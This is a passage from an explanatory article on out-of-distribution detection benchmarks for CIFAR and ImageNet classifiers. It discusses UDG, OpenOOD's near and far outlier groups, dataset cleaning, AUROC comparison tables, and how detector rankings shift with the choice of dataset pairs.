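| MCD | 73.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 74.8 |
| UDG | 36.2 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 79.6 |

With CIFAR-10, ODIN had a better FPR95 than the baseline but an AUROC about 7 points lower. With CIFAR-100, ODIN and the baseline were nearly equal on both metrics.

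UDG clusters labelled CIFAR images and unlabelled Tiny ImageNet images by their features. When more than 80% of a cluster has the same CIFAR label, UDG gives that label to the unlabelled images in the cluster. For example, a cluster of 85 labelled dogs and 15 unlabelled images would add 15 images to the dog class. UDG then trains the network to be uncertain about the remaining unlabelled images. The three methods at the bottom of the table all trained on Tiny ImageNet's training images, which come from the same classes as one of the test sets. UDG's lead on that test set partly reflects this advantage, but with CIFAR-10 it also led on the other five.

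### OpenOOD's choice of datasets

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) next went beyond repairing individual sets and provided a common codebase with fixed test sets, so that different groups could compare methods under the same conditions. The team complained that scores on some existing benchmarks were already above 99%, where further gains meant little, and that papers preprocessed images differently. Jingkang Yang led both this project and SC-OOD.

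They divided the outlier sets into two groups. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID dataset only in what the images show, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures and Places365. They used SC-OOD's lists to remove images that show ID classes, deleting 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. The CIFAR benchmarks do not include LSUN or iSUN.

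Deleting images of familiar classes is more lenient than relabelling them. Under SC-OOD, a detector loses points for rejecting a Tiny ImageNet dog, but OpenOOD's standard tests leave such images out, so a detector that rejected everything from Tiny ImageNet would lose no points.

The cleaning may also be incomplete for CIFAR-100. The OpenOOD paper reports removing 1,305 Places365 images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but SC-OOD found 1,305 overlapping images for CIFAR-10 and 2,727 for CIFAR-100. Unless the paper contains a misprint, many scenes containing CIFAR-100 classes probably remain among the outliers.

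Zhang and colleagues kept the division into near and far groups in version 1.5, released in 2023. They replaced Fashion-MNIST with SVHN in the far group and held out 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning, so that no method could tune on the test classes. Citing Tack and colleagues, they excluded the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files because the artifacts "make detection trivial and much less meaningful".

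The table gives AUROC in percent from Zhang and colleagues for methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
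| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 66.0 |
| Gram matrix | 58.7 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 73.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |

The detectors that had beaten the baseline by the widest margins on ODIN's files now trailed it on both near groups. The two that read early layers did worst, and on CIFAR-100's near group they were close to chance or below it. That fits the earlier evidence that early layers respond strongly to fine texture. The datasets explain only part of the contrast with older results. Anirudh and Thiagarajan had measured an AUROC of 83.6% for the Gram-matrix detector with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, far above the 58.7% here. The network, the settings or the implementation must account for part of that gap.

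High scores on the far group remain hard to interpret because, even though Zhang and colleagues removed files with processing faults, a detector can still separate SVHN and the greyscale MNIST digits from CIFAR photographs by simple pixel statistics. The near group is a better test of whether a detector recognises new objects, but the classifier's difficulty with Tiny ImageNet's familiar pictures suggests that Tiny ImageNet also differs from CIFAR in appearance.

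Class overlap also affected results on larger images. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues had inspected 400 random images from each of several outlier sets for ImageNet and marked those that contained no ImageNet class. Zhang and colleagues compared results on the full sets with results on the verified images. The softmax baseline's AUROC rose from 75.2% to 84.4% on a set of species photographs and from 80.6% to 86.0% on Places. On four other sets, it changed by less than 4 points. Although the verified subsets were small (172 images for species and 153 for Places), Zhang and colleagues left both sets out of the ImageNet benchmark.

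They still preferred pairs of datasets to tests that split a single dataset by class. They argued that such splits are suited to studying near outliers but reduce the number of classes and make the task less like real use. ImageNet-OOD, which appeared later in 2023, partly addresses this objection because it takes hundreds of new classes from the same source as the training images.

### Rankings across 16 pairs

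If a detector's lead depends on the outlier set, a paper's choice of pairs can decide which method looks best. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested this with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets. Their outliers came from those three datasets and from CelebA (faces), STL-10, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. They excluded combinations with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs. They trained a ResNet-34 the same way each time and gave the detectors no outliers for tuning.

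ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but ODIN would have ranked first in a paper that used only the other four. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on only three pairs, probably because its covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few examples. Tuning on outliers did not make either detector better on every pair. With the full training data, the Mahalanobis detector then beat ODIN on 11 of the 16.

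The researchers concluded that none of the methods is inherently better than the others. That is a strict reading of the counts, since winning 14 of 16 pairs is fairly consistent. But in Zhang and colleagues' later tests on different pairs, the average results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were mostly below the baseline's. The networks and settings also differed, so the choice of pairs probably isn't the only reason for the reversal.

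Detector rankings can change even without processing faults. Tajwar and colleagues showed how with two small constructed datasets of points on a plane. In one, the outliers lie far from both ID classes and far from the boundary between them. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it gives the outliers higher confidence than any ID point, and the softmax baseline's AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point scores 100%.

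In the other dataset, the outliers lie close to the boundary, and a few stray ID points lie near them. Confidence is low near the boundary, so the softmax baseline scores 100%. The distance detector scores only 32.5%, because the outliers have close neighbours in the training data while many ID points are widely spread. A change in the detectors' ranking between two dataset pairs therefore does not prove that either pair contains artifacts.

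### Continued use of the old files

Researchers adopted the repaired datasets unevenly. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test sets in more than 100 papers from leading conferences. They found no common choice of outliers and reported that several papers had used unrealistic or faulty data. They also noted that the pytorch-ood library still included ODIN's resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files.

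Groups usually reuse the old files so that they can compare their results with published tables. A group that switches to a repaired set has to rerun every earlier detector, which discourages switching. OpenOOD reduces this work because version 1.5 includes about 40 methods and an online leaderboard, but its results can't be compared with those from ODIN's files.

There is also more than one repair to choose from. OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks do not include LSUN (FIX) or ImageNet (FIX), and neither those two datasets nor SC-OOD includes a rebuilt version of iSUN. SC-OOD was still in use in December 2025, when *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new training method for it. Like UDG, the method learns from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. It uses an energy score to sort them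 into ID, OOD and a third group that it discards as too uncertain. It is unclear how many papers from 2025 and 2026 still test on the unrepaired LSUN, iSUN and Tiny ImageNet files.
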